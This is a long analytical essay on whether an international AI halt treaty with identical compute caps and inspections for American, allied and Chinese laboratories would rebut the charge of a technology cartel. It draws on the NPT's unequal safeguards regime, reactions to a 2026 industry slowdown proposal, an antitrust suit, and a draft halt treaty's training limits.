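# Would identical limits and inspections for the leading AI states answer the charge of a technology cartel?

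## The cartel charge and the argument from equal rules

An AI halt is an agreed stop to training or research that would push general AI capabilities past a set limit. Most plans for a halt begin with a few states, the halt coalition, that adopt it first and then try to bring in or restrain the others. The founders would have to include the leading AI states, whose laboratories train the most capable models. These are currently the United States and China, along with American allies that host laboratories or make key chip equipment.

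The limit is usually a cap on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute suits a treaty because an outsider can estimate it from the hardware. Suppose 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run at 40 per cent of that speed for thirty days. They will carry out about 10²⁵ operations. An inspector who knows the number of chips and the length of the run can estimate that total without seeing the model.

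Critics charge that a halt coalition would be a technology cartel, in which the leaders protect their technological lead by stopping everyone else. This cartel charge draws on the precedent of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which treats states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states and all other parties as non-nuclear-weapon states. The non-nuclear-weapon states give up such weapons and accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material, while the nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals and don't have to accept comparable inspections.

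One reply to the charge is to write an AI treaty without two classes of states. American, allied and Chinese laboratories would face the same limits and inspections as anyone else's. Whether that answers the critics depends a good deal on what they mean by "cartel".

### Two meanings of "cartel"

In economics, a cartel is a group of independent competitors who agree to compete less, by holding down output, fixing prices or dividing up customers, so that together they earn more than they would by competing. Cartel members accept limits on themselves, as members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) do when they accept quotas on their own oil production.

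A textbook calculation shows why and when self-restraint can be profitable. Three identical firms sell a product that costs nothing to make, and the price equals 100 minus the total quantity sold. Each firm, or group of firms acting together, picks the quantity that earns it the most given what the others sell.

| Arrangement | Firms A and B sell, each | Firm C sells | Price | A and B earn, each | C earns |
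|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three compete | 25 | 25 | 25 | 625 | 625 |
| A and B restrain themselves, C stays free | 16.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 556 | 1,111 |
| All three keep the same quota | 16.7 | 16.7 | 50 | 833 | 833 |

A and B limit their sales by exactly the same amount in the second and third rows. This loses them money and benefits C when C is free of the quota, but it raises their profits when C keeps the quota too. So a cartel has a reason to draw outsiders in. It also has a reason to inspect, because any one firm could raise its profit from 833 to 1,111 by secretly selling 33.3 while the other two kept to their quotas. Identical quotas with inspections are therefore compatible with a cartel, and are more or less how an effective one works.

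The cartel analogy fits AI only loosely in one important respect. A halt limits progress but not sales, so a laboratory could sell as much access to its existing models as it liked. The restraint would protect rank, since whoever is ahead when progress stops stays ahead and no longer has to pay for the race. Firm C benefits from the quota in the table only because it starts level with the others. The table leaves out the grievance of a firm or state that starts behind.

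Joint restraint doesn't always deserve to be called a cartel. Fishing states that agree on catch quotas also hold down output together, but few people mind, because the quotas keep the fish from running out. Whether an agreement deserves the label depends on what the restraint achieves and who gains by it, as well as on its form.

In a looser, political sense, a cartel is a club that exempts itself from the rules it makes for others. People who call the NPT a cartel usually mean this. An economic cartel, by contrast, works only if its members obey the limit. If a laboratory in California stops training and lets inspectors in, that is good evidence against the charge of self-exemption, but it does almost nothing to show whether the leaders form an economic cartel.

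The economic sense of "cartel" was current in September 2026, when American executives called for slower AI development and commentators began to speak of an "AI OPEC". Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubted that one would form, because Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted no part in it and technology executives are habitually cutthroat competitors. Meta would be firm C in the second row. This is a fair reason to doubt a voluntary pact among companies, but a weaker reason to doubt a treaty, since inspections and penalties are meant to remove the reward for staying out.

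### Five complaints inside the charge

In the cartel charge, "serves" can refer to what a coalition does or to what its members want from it. Critics switch between these meanings, and among at least five grievances about the coalition's actions or its members' aims. Each grievance would take different evidence to refute.

1. The exemption complaint: the leaders impose limits or inspections that they do not accept themselves. A treaty with a single set of obligations would refute it on paper, and a record of inspectors entering American and Chinese laboratories on the same terms as any others would refute it in practice.
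2. The gap complaint: a halt preserves the capability gap, the difference between what the leaders' AI systems and industries can do and what others' can do. To refute it one would have to show that the gap closes under the halt at least as fast as it would have closed without one.
3. The supply complaint: the leaders decide who may have advanced chips, the machines that make them, and the best models. This fails if any state that keeps the rules can get these things on the same terms as the leaders' own companies, with no leader holding a veto.
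4. The rule-making complaint: the leaders write the rules and the others may only sign. It fails if states outside the founding group have enough votes to change the limits, and a say in who inspects.
5. The motive complaint: the leaders want the halt for commercial or strategic advantage, and safety is the excuse. Motives are hard to observe, so the best available test is conduct at a point where safety and advantage part, for instance whether the leaders would keep to a halt that was costing them their lead.

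A treaty could pass one of these tests and fail another. The complaint about motive differs from the others because it could be entirely true of a treaty that was still fair and necessary. It is a reason to read the text with suspicion, but it doesn't show that the text is defective.

### The charge as critics made it in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him the same day. His plan differed considerably from a treaty with identical rules. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that it also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment. Amodei wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over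 authoritarian states, according to enikos.gr's *Κίνα*, a Greek account of Guardian reporting. The reactions to his essay are good evidence of which complaints people hold, but weaker evidence of how the same people would receive a treaty that sent inspectors into Anthropic.

Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, gathered the views of Chinese experts for Global Times, a state-run newspaper. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, made two of the five complaints. He made the gap complaint when he said American companies wanted to keep competitors from narrowing the technological divide. He made the exemption complaint when he predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." His version concerns conduct, since he expects the leaders to cheat whatever the rules say. Li Yong, of the China Association of International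 Trade, made the commercial version of the motive complaint, calling the talk of runaway AI a packaged narrative that capital uses to protect its own interests.

The same article cited Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. A halt at that point would freeze a small gap, but it would also stop a competitor that was catching up, and Ma sees that as the halt's whole purpose.

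Two other Chinese statements give more detail than Global Times did. The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации* quotes Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, as writing that some countries use their accumulated advantages in AI to restrict other states' access to advanced technology in the name of national security. This is the supply complaint, and American export controls on chips give it a factual basis. China Daily, another state paper, made the rule-making complaint. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* quotes it comparing the executives' plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Amodei had written that global pacing would require cooperation with China, but the men who endorsed his plan that day all ran American-owned laboratories.

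State newspapers have an obvious interest in making the charge, but companies with no stake in Chinese strategy said much the same, so rivalry between two powers does not explain all of it. David Bellamy is a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI tools with backing from the United Arab Emirates. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, he argued that in an industry-wide freeze whoever has the strongest model today will dominate the market. He put his institute's model about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. His complaint is only about this gap. He assumes that the leaders freeze along with everyone else and does not accuse them of exempting themselves.

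It is open to doubt whether the strongest model would take the market, since that happens only if customers pay for strength. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports many users moving from expensive frontier models to cheaper ones such as China's DeepSeek V4 Pro. A follower with a good cheap model might therefore do quite well in a frozen market. That would soften Bellamy's commercial worry, but it would do little for a state that cares about the strongest systems for military or scientific reasons.

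Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, also complained in NPR's report that a slowdown would entrench a handful of laboratories already ahead in computing power, money and access to customers. His complaint covers more than models, because a cap on training would leave a rival's data centres and customer base unchanged. Frosst objected only to a "blanket, privately coordinated" slowdown, so part of his objection is about who makes the rules, and a public treaty might meet that part. Canada is an American ally, which suggests that a halt coalition would also face the charge from its own side.

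The word "cartel" was in use on the American right by October. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that the kind of regulation Amodei favours would impose costs that only large, established companies could meet, and alleged that the outside evaluators he favours have ties to Anthropic. The argument about costs is a reminder that the same rule can cost two parties very different amounts. The allegation about evaluators belongs under rule-making, because whoever chooses the inspectors has considerable control over how the rules are interpreted.

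### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, within a week of the essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini took the cartel charge, in its economic sense, to court. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. Huamani (2026) sets out their case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs allege that the companies reached an agreement largely through the public statements of 12 September, and that it began forming in July, when senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They argue that subscribers get less value for their money when rivals agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition.

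The plaintiffs accept that each company may decide by itself to slow down, but they say the law forbids the companies to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). So the suit makes the motive complaint in its commercial form, with the plaintiffs' lead lawyer speaking of "private self-serving agreements", and makes the rule-making complaint against private rule-makers. It does not make the exemption complaint, since its whole grievance is that the four companies bound themselves.

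Amodei had anticipated the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

The case has so far been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to split off the claims against it and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate the claims, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling did not decide whether an unlawful agreement existed.

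Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* describes a second suit, in which four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court in November to stop five companies, including Meta, from developing or deploying new models. If a judge granted the request, the companies would slow down at least as much as under any pact, but they would have made no agreement and so would not be a cartel in the economist's sense. Bellamy's institute would still be six months behind, so the complaint about the gap can be true without a cartel.

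### How far the leaders' own words support the charge

Critics who make the motive complaint can point to public statements. In a policy paper on two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic holds that democracies must lead in AI, that they have a substantial lead in compute, and that the present task is largely to avoid squandering it. President Trump, who rejected the slowdown, told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, as quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

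These statements show that leading figures want to keep the capability gap, but not that the safety case is a pretext. Someone can sincerely fear both losing control of AI and a Chinese lead, and Amodei says he fears both. The critics could therefore be wrong that keeping the gap is the only motive.

### The argument from equal rules

Supporters of an equal treaty can put their reply in three steps:

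1. The cartel charge rests on exemption: a halt coalition is a technology cartel because its leading members escape the limits and inspections that they impose on others.
2. Identical limits and inspections, applied to American, allied and Chinese laboratories as to all others, end the exemption.
3. So under identical limits and inspections the cartel charge fails.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "rests on" means. If there can be no cartel without exemption, the argument is valid, because identical rules would remove the exemption. If exemption is only one of several ways to be a cartel, the argument fails, because the leading states could still be a cartel in another way. On either reading, it is hard to deny that identical rules end exemption and so answer the complaint about it, but that is only one of the five complaints.

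The first premise has some support. The NPT made exemption the best-known grievance about arms control, and Ma also describes exemption when he pictures leaders who keep running while others stop. Bellamy and the subscribers are evidence against the premise, since both object to a restraint that they expect the leaders to share. A defender of the premise can reply that theirs is a different complaint, because being behind when a fair rule arrives is bad luck and "cartel" is the wrong word for the rule. This is a serious reply, but we can't judge it without knowing how large the remaining gap would be and what the leaders would offer those who are behind.

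The second premise looks safer but could fail in two ways. The leaders may evade rules that are identical on paper, as Ma predicts. Or all parties may follow the same rules, but the rules may burden some more than others. No party would then be exempt, but the unequal burden would feel rather like an exemption.

Showing that the charge is false of a particular treaty is also a different task from persuading the people who make it to change their minds, or at least to sign. Either can happen without the other. A state might think the treaty a cartel and join anyway in return for chips. Another might find no fault in the text and stay out because it does not believe that the leaders will comply. Amodei raised the same concern about compliance from the American side when he wrote, as quoted by NPR, that any agreement with China must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be limited enough that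 cheating would not be militarily fatal.

Bellamy works for an institute that a freeze would hurt, and Anthropic would enter a freeze near the front. These interests make their arguments less persuasive but don't make them wrong. A halt coalition needs the cartel charge to be false so that the treaty is fair. It also needs the states outside to believe the charge is false, because otherwise firm C stays unrestricted.

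## How the NPT exempted the nuclear-weapon states from full inspection

The complaint about exemptions draws much of its force from the NPT, which exempts the nuclear-weapon states both from giving up their weapons and from full inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Critics tend to conflate the two exemptions. In 1967 the American government tried to make up for the exemption from inspection while keeping its weapons. The outcome is a fair historical test of whether leading states that share inspections, but not limits, can quiet a charge of discrimination.

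### The two sets of promises

The nuclear-weapon states promise in Article I not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear-weapon state make them. The non-nuclear-weapon states promise in Article II not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them. Neither article stops a nuclear-weapon state from building more for itself.

The main duty in Article III falls only on the non-nuclear-weapon states, which must accept safeguards on all the uranium, plutonium and thorium in their peaceful nuclear activities. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection that the IAEA carries out. The article also bars every party from exporting nuclear material, or equipment designed for making it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material. Exports to nuclear-weapon states carry no such condition.

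Articles IV and VI contain most of what the non-nuclear states got in return. Article IV affirms the right of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline. Article VI was added late. The joint American and Soviet draft of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in general terms, in its preamble, and Mexico was the first government to ask for a separate article, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a guide to declassified American documents.

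### Comprehensive safeguards, step by step

In 1971 the IAEA's board approved INFCIRC/153, a model safeguards agreement for non-nuclear-weapon states. Safeguards under such an agreement are called comprehensive because they apply to all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities.

The state first sends the IAEA a report listing all that material, along with design information on each plant that handles any of it. It must also run a national accounting system, whose records the IAEA checks.

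After that the work is mostly bookkeeping. Each plant reports what comes in and what goes out, and from time to time its operator measures what is actually there. The IAEA compares the books with the measurement:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 800 and ships 780. It should have 120 left. If the operator finds 116, 4 kilograms are unaccounted for. Somebody may have taken them, or the measurements may be off. An error of 1 per cent on 800 kilograms is 8 kilograms, the amount the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Accounting alone can't show which explanation is right, so inspectors also seal containers, install cameras and take samples.

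Routine inspections check a facility's records against what is actually there. The model agreement limits the inspector-days they can take, partly to reassure industry. Reactors may receive an average of up to 50 inspector-days each per year. For a plant that processes plutonium, the limit is 30 × √E inspector-days per year, where E is its stock or its yearly throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. With E at 800, as in the plant above, the limit is about 850 inspector-days, enough for more than two inspectors on site every day of the year.

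The IAEA can also request a special inspection, beyond the usual places, when it finds a state's information and explanations inadequate. The state must agree before inspectors can enter, though the IAEA's board can declare the matter urgent and report a refusal to the UN Security Council. North Korea refused such a request in 1993.

The system relies heavily on what states declare, and some made false declarations. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads nuclear grantmaking at Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that in the 1990s the IAEA found that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and Iraq had a covert weapons programme. The IAEA responded with the additional protocol, an optional supplement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. By June 2025, 138 states with comprehensive agreements had an additional protocol in force, according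 to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

States under these agreements have the same obligations but are not inspected equally often. The IAEA estimates how long each state would need to turn its civilian industry to making weapons, and it puts more effort into checking routes to a bomb that are short or involve sensitive material, such as separated plutonium. The same 2025 report calls this a way to "differentiate between States without discrimination". A single method, applied to every state, is meant to send more inspectors to a country with an enrichment plant than to one with only one research reactor. The IAEA has not yet assessed how the latest version of the method would apply to the nuclear-weapon states.

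### The voluntary offer

A nuclear-weapon state accepts safeguards under a different kind of agreement, the voluntary offer. The state lists eligible facilities, leaving out any it considers important to national security, and the IAEA chooses which of them, if any, to inspect. Inspectors use much the same accounting and checks there as elsewhere, but the state may withdraw material from safeguards under the terms of the agreement.

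| | Comprehensive agreement | Voluntary offer agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who has one | Non-nuclear-weapon states, because Article III requires it | The five nuclear-weapon states, by choice |
| Material covered | All material in peaceful activities | Material at the facilities the IAEA picks |
| Who chooses the sites | Nobody: every site with such material is covered | The state makes the list and the IAEA picks from it |
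| Taking material out | Only in defined cases, such as fuel for a submarine reactor | The state may withdraw it, military use included |
| What a clean result means | The state's declared material is in peaceful use | Material at the chosen sites stayed in peaceful use or left as the agreement allows |

The bottom row shows why a clean result for a nuclear-weapon state means little. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that material at "selected facilities" in the five states had remained in peaceful activities or had left safeguards as the agreements provide. That conclusion does not cover any other facilities in those states.

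The five offers differ a good deal. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024) explains that the United States and Britain make all their civilian facilities eligible for safeguards, while China and Russia have accepted less. All five states also have additional protocols. The American one provides access similar to that required of non-nuclear-weapon states, the French and British ones provide somewhat less, and the Chinese and Russian ones provide no such access.

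### The quarrel of 1965 to 1968

The United States and the Soviet Union began presenting draft treaties in 1965 at the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which they co-chaired. On 24 August 1967 they submitted identical drafts, leaving the article on safeguards blank because they could not agree on it. That day President Johnson (1967), in *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, defended the two classes of states. He argued that the issue was now whether nations would together keep a bad situation from getting worse, rather than whether some had the weapons and others did not.

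Some of the strongest opposition over inspection came from America's allies, whose objections fill many pages of a declassified U.S. State Department history. On 1 September the Soviet co-chairman, Alexei Roshchin, proposed a text under which each non-nuclear-weapon state would accept IAEA safeguards. Wilhelm Grewe, West Germany's ambassador to NATO, called the text discriminatory. Roberto Gaja of the Italian foreign ministry told the Americans that Italy's constitution forbade treaties that imposed obligations without an adequate return.

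Gaja also expected nuclear investment to flow to France if it escaped Euratom's controls. France belonged with Italy and West Germany to Euratom, the European atomic energy community, which had its own inspectors. Because France had the bomb, the treaty would not subject it to IAEA inspection. John Leddy, the American official who heard this, doubted that investment would flow there. Japan's ambassador in Geneva reported that Japanese industry disliked the IAEA's existing procedures and feared that the Soviet text would let Moscow demand inspection of every facility. The National Security Archive recounts that State Department intelligence found strong unhappiness in Italy over the "second-class status" of the non-nuclear nations.

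It is hard to tell how far these governments wanted equal treatment and how far they wanted to avoid inspection. Adrian Fisher, deputy head of the American arms control agency, thought a German note of November 1967 amounted to a claim that the IAEA could send no inspectors into Euratom's territory. Yuli Vorontsov, a Soviet diplomat, suspected that the Euratom countries wanted special treatment to evade inspection. Both men were arguing against the German position and had reason to describe it unfavorably. Still, a state that complains of unequal inspection can be satisfied by more inspection of others or less of itself, and the Germans pressed for both.

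The obvious remedy was to put the nuclear-weapon states under Article III too, but Leddy told Gaja that the Soviets would not accept safeguards and that insisting on them would block agreement on the article. As a compromise, the Canadians said they were ready to reconsider their own objection to discrimination if the United States and Britain publicly promised to accept safeguards on their peaceful nuclear activities.

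On 2 December 1967, President Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities, government and private, except those with direct national security significance, once the treaty's safeguards applied. He said the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". The Press' *Nuclear Treaty Appeals* (1967), a New Zealand newspaper report, said the offer covered more than 80 reactors and left out only six, all in military establishments. American officials stressed that the offer was voluntary. Britain made a similar offer two days later.

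Italy's president welcomed the speech at once, and Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, called it "a significant step in the direction of equality and mutuality of controls". But on 6 December, according to the U.S. Department of State history, Germany still wanted an assurance that safeguards would be reciprocal and non-discriminatory, and Italy had reservations about all three texts under discussion. The deadlock ended in January 1968, when the Soviets accepted an American draft of 2 November that the Euratom countries had generally preferred.

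The offer clearly improved the mood. It is less certain that it won signatures, because the allies got better terms for Euratom at about the same time, and neither West Germany nor Italy was ready to sign when the treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. West Germany signed in 1969, after Brandt had become chancellor. The main duty in Article III still applied only to non-nuclear-weapon states, so a later American government could narrow its offer without breaking the NPT.

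### What became of the offer

The American voluntary offer agreement took effect in 1980, thirteen years after the speech, and by 1989 the other four nuclear-weapon states had agreements too. In 2023 the IAEA had a total of ten facilities under safeguards in the five states. The table combines the 2023 totals with Hiroshima for Global Peace's description of the sites in 2022, when the totals were the same.

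| State | Facilities under safeguards, 2023 | What they were in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2 | A power reactor and an enrichment plant |
| France | 3 | A fuel fabrication plant, a reprocessing plant and an enrichment plant |
| Russia | 1 | A storage facility |
| United Kingdom | 3 | An enrichment plant and two storage facilities |
| United States | 1 | A storage facility |

The corresponding figure for Japan was 126 and for Germany 65. These counts include planned plants and plants being dismantled, so not all of Germany's 65 are working sites. The United States had only one, a storage facility, although it runs more power reactors than any other country. Worldwide, the IAEA worked at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024, and the nuclear-weapon states accounted for under 1 per cent of them. Their total had changed little in recent years. Hiroshima for Global Peace listed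 eleven facilities for 2019, the extra one being a Chinese research reactor. The IAEA does not publish how many inspections it makes in these states.

The United States and Britain have made far more sites eligible for inspection than the IAEA has picked, so restrictions by the nuclear-weapon states are at most only part of the reason the list of inspected sites is short. Mark Hibbs, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the IAEA's choice in Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013). Safeguards cost money, and the IAEA usually learns almost nothing from safeguarding one more plant in a state that already has the bomb. Such a state has no need to divert fuel from a power station because it can lawfully make plutonium for weapons elsewhere.

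After President Clinton proposed a treaty in 1993 to end the production of bomb material, the IAEA calculated that putting all civilian nuclear activities in the nuclear-weapon states under safeguards would cost more than twice its annual safeguards budget. In 1996 Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States made a broader estimate that included India, Pakistan and Israel as well as the five nuclear-weapon states. It counted about 875 locations and estimated that safeguarding their nuclear material would take 35,000 person-days of inspection a year, compared with the 8,200 the IAEA required at the time. That averages 40 person-days per location, so the expense would come mostly from the number of sites and not from unusually heavy inspection of each.

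Hibbs repeatedly asked about the policy during Mohamed ElBaradei's twelve years as head of the IAEA, which ended in 2009. He was always told that the agency would add safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states only for a specific benefit, or if a member state paid. The safeguards it did apply there fit this policy and had little to do with fairness. The United States paid the IAEA to verify that it was diluting highly enriched uranium. Inspectors went to an enrichment plant in China because Russia's contract to supply the plant required it. Commercial contracts also required some of the safeguards on plutonium in France and Britain.

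Inspecting a nuclear-weapon state would be more valuable, Hibbs notes, if the IAEA safeguarded all the state's peaceful nuclear material, since it could then tell whether any was passing to the military. It would be more valuable still if the state had promised to stop making material for bombs. Inspecting these states therefore had little value largely because the NPT set so few limits on them. An AI halt that bound American and Chinese laboratories to the same cap as everyone else would remove that excuse for exempting the leaders from full inspection, because inspectors could check whether they were keeping to the cap.

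### Inspection or disarmament

Non-nuclear states have kept raising the issue of unequal inspection. Parties to the NPT have discussed it repeatedly since the 1980s at their review conferences, held about every five years. In 2010 the parties called by consensus for wider safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states, but they softened the call with references to economy and the IAEA's resources, and they linked universal comprehensive safeguards to the complete elimination of nuclear weapons. At a board meeting in June 2013, one of the IAEA's governors again urged the five nuclear-weapon states to widen their safeguards offers, especially to enrichment and reprocessing plants.

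Hibbs nevertheless concluded in Arms Control Wonk that developing countries and most other non-nuclear states cared far more about the nuclear-weapon states' duty to disarm than about unequal safeguards. He did not expect wider inspections of the nuclear-weapon states to win over governments that were withholding support from other measures, such as the nuclear test ban. This is the judgement of one close observer of the IAEA, who offers no survey of governments to support it.

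Hibbs found that most advanced states did not want a significant increase in the IAEA's safeguards resources, even to cover more material in the nuclear-weapon states, and neither did developing countries with little to safeguard. This is some evidence that wider inspection of the nuclear-weapon states was a low priority for them, since governments' spending often shows their priorities better than their conference statements do. The evidence is not conclusive, because a state with one research reactor can fairly ask why it should pay to have American power stations inspected. The nuclear-weapon states could pay for the inspections themselves, as they already do for much of the IAEA's extra work, but other states would then worry about the inspectors' independence. The governor who asked for wider offers in 2013 raised that concern.

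In 2023, during preparations for the 2026 review conference, the non-aligned countries demanded that the nuclear-weapon states accept the same full-scope safeguards as everyone else, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace. The yearbook of the UN disarmament office, UNODA, describes growing frustration among non-nuclear-weapon states at the 2024 session over the lack of tangible progress on disarmament, and mounting doubt about whether the nuclear-weapon states meant to keep their promises. Governments can press both demands at once, and neither statement ranks them. Hibbs's ranking of inspection second to disarmament looks right, but the 2023 demand shows that inspection still mattered ten years after he wrote.

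Priorities also differed between states. In 1967 Italy, West Germany and Japan, which had large nuclear industries, fought hardest over inspection, while Mexico and India pressed for disarmament. Inspections would hardly have affected a country with few reactors, which would have been more concerned that five states could threaten it with weapons it had given up.

Johnson offered these countries some inspection of the leaders but no change in the leaders' limits. Equal rules for AI would change both, so the offer's modest effect is weak evidence against them. It is stronger evidence against a scheme in which the leading AI states admit inspectors but keep a higher cap.

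### The treaty as a cartel

Those who see the NPT as a cartel can point to its two classes of state and to how it was negotiated. The American and Soviet governments wrote the joint drafts. In December 1967 Vorontsov told an American official that the two governments had only a month or two to settle the text, because the non-nuclear powers were ganging up on them. France's defence minister, Pierre Messmer, argued in early 1968 that the treaty would force non-nuclear states to tie themselves more closely to the nuclear powers. France had its own bomb, so he can hardly have been speaking as a victim. India's foreign secretary said that his country would not give up an iota of its independence by signing, and Brazil called the treaty an affront to its sovereignty. All these complaints are in the National Security Archive's collection.

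"Cartel" fits the treaty well in the political sense of a club whose members exempt themselves from its rules. It fits less well in the economist's sense, because the nuclear-weapon states accepted no quota on their own weapons and kept competing fiercely with one another. By Robichaud's figure in Asterisk, the United States and the Soviet Union were still aiming 57,000 nuclear weapons at each other when the Cold War ended. They did agree to keep newcomers out. Article I is a joint promise not to supply weapons, and after India's nuclear test of 1974 the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to set common guidelines on sensitive exports.

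Vikram Sarabhai, the head of India's atomic energy commission, argued against the treaty on the grounds that its rules were unequal. Some engineers then hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours, and the treaty would stop non-nuclear states from making devices to do this. Sarabhai told an American official in April 1968 that all nations should be allowed to make such devices or none should. He also wanted a freeze on the superpowers' nuclear posture. He opposed an Indian explosives programme within his own government, so his objection wasn't simply a cover for an Indian bomb. But the government tested a nuclear device six years later and called it peaceful. Both a sincere demand for equal treatment and a wish to keep the option of a bomb had supported India's opposition to the treaty.

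Defenders of the treaty reply that non-nuclear states joined because it made them safer. Two neighbours might each prefer to do without the bomb if the other does, but build one if they suspected the other of doing so. Each would then gain from inspections of the other's plants, whether or not the same inspectors visited America. The American arms control agency made a similar argument in December 1967, when a State Department official proposed dropping compulsory safeguards. It said that only safeguards on Israeli facilities would remove Egypt's suspicions of Israel. Other states' decisions at the time also fit this argument, since Pakistan would not sign unless India did, and Brazil's refusal kept Argentina and Chile out.

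Robichaud adds that many states got protection from a nuclear-armed ally in exchange for forgoing nuclear weapons of their own, and that the treaty helped establish a norm against acquiring them. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. The treaty's contribution to this lower number is disputed. The political scientist Etel Solingen credits it with some successes but thinks leaders' concern for their political survival at home may have mattered more.

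Even if the treaty made most members safer, it could still be a cartel in the political sense, because a club can benefit outsiders while exempting itself. Whether the benefit justifies the exemption is a separate question. The security argument is a stronger reply to the complaint about motive, because states that gained security had a reason to want the treaty whatever Washington and Moscow were after.

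The treaty's inspections offered much more reassurance to some states than to others. Brazil and Argentina worried about each other, and the treaty would put both under inspection. India worried about China, which had tested its first bomb in 1964 and so was exempt. Inspecting Pakistan would not have eased that worry. Sarabhai asked for stronger guarantees against threats by nuclear states, but in February 1968 Vorontsov concluded that the Americans and Soviets could not agree even on a joint promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members. Indira Gandhi, the prime minister, had already told the Canadians that because of China she saw no alternative to keeping the option of a bomb.

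## What identical limits and inspections would require of AI laboratories

The NPT put no cap on the leaders' own arsenals, so inspecting their civilian plants proved little. An AI treaty that limited every state would have to settle who may train what, on which chips, and who may inspect them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, published a draft of such a treaty in November 2025. Its clauses are detailed enough to show how far the rules are the same for every state.

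*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles under which the United States and China would found a coalition and then bring in nearly every other state. The aim is to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues admit that the plan would give up the American lead in AI and that the political will for it does not yet exist. They describe their numbers as best guesses.

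### Limits on training, chips and research

Article IV sorts training runs by the total number of operations they use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | Free of oversight |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs a report beforehand, approval and monitoring, and may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a model that existed before the agreement, above 10²³ | Banned |

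These limits are low by the industry's standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. A developer using the 10,000 chips in the earlier example would need permission for any run longer than about 42 minutes and would break the ban in about three days. The drafters set the limits low on purpose because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They use compute as a stand-in for capability and leave room for error.

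Companies may keep running and selling existing models. The lower cap of 10²³ keeps them from turning an old model into a much stronger one. As written, this cap applies to each run, not to the total across runs, so inspectors would have to watch for companies splitting one large retraining into many small ones. Rewriting a model's instructions doesn't count as training. The Coalition Technical Body (CTB), the agreement's technical staff, could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

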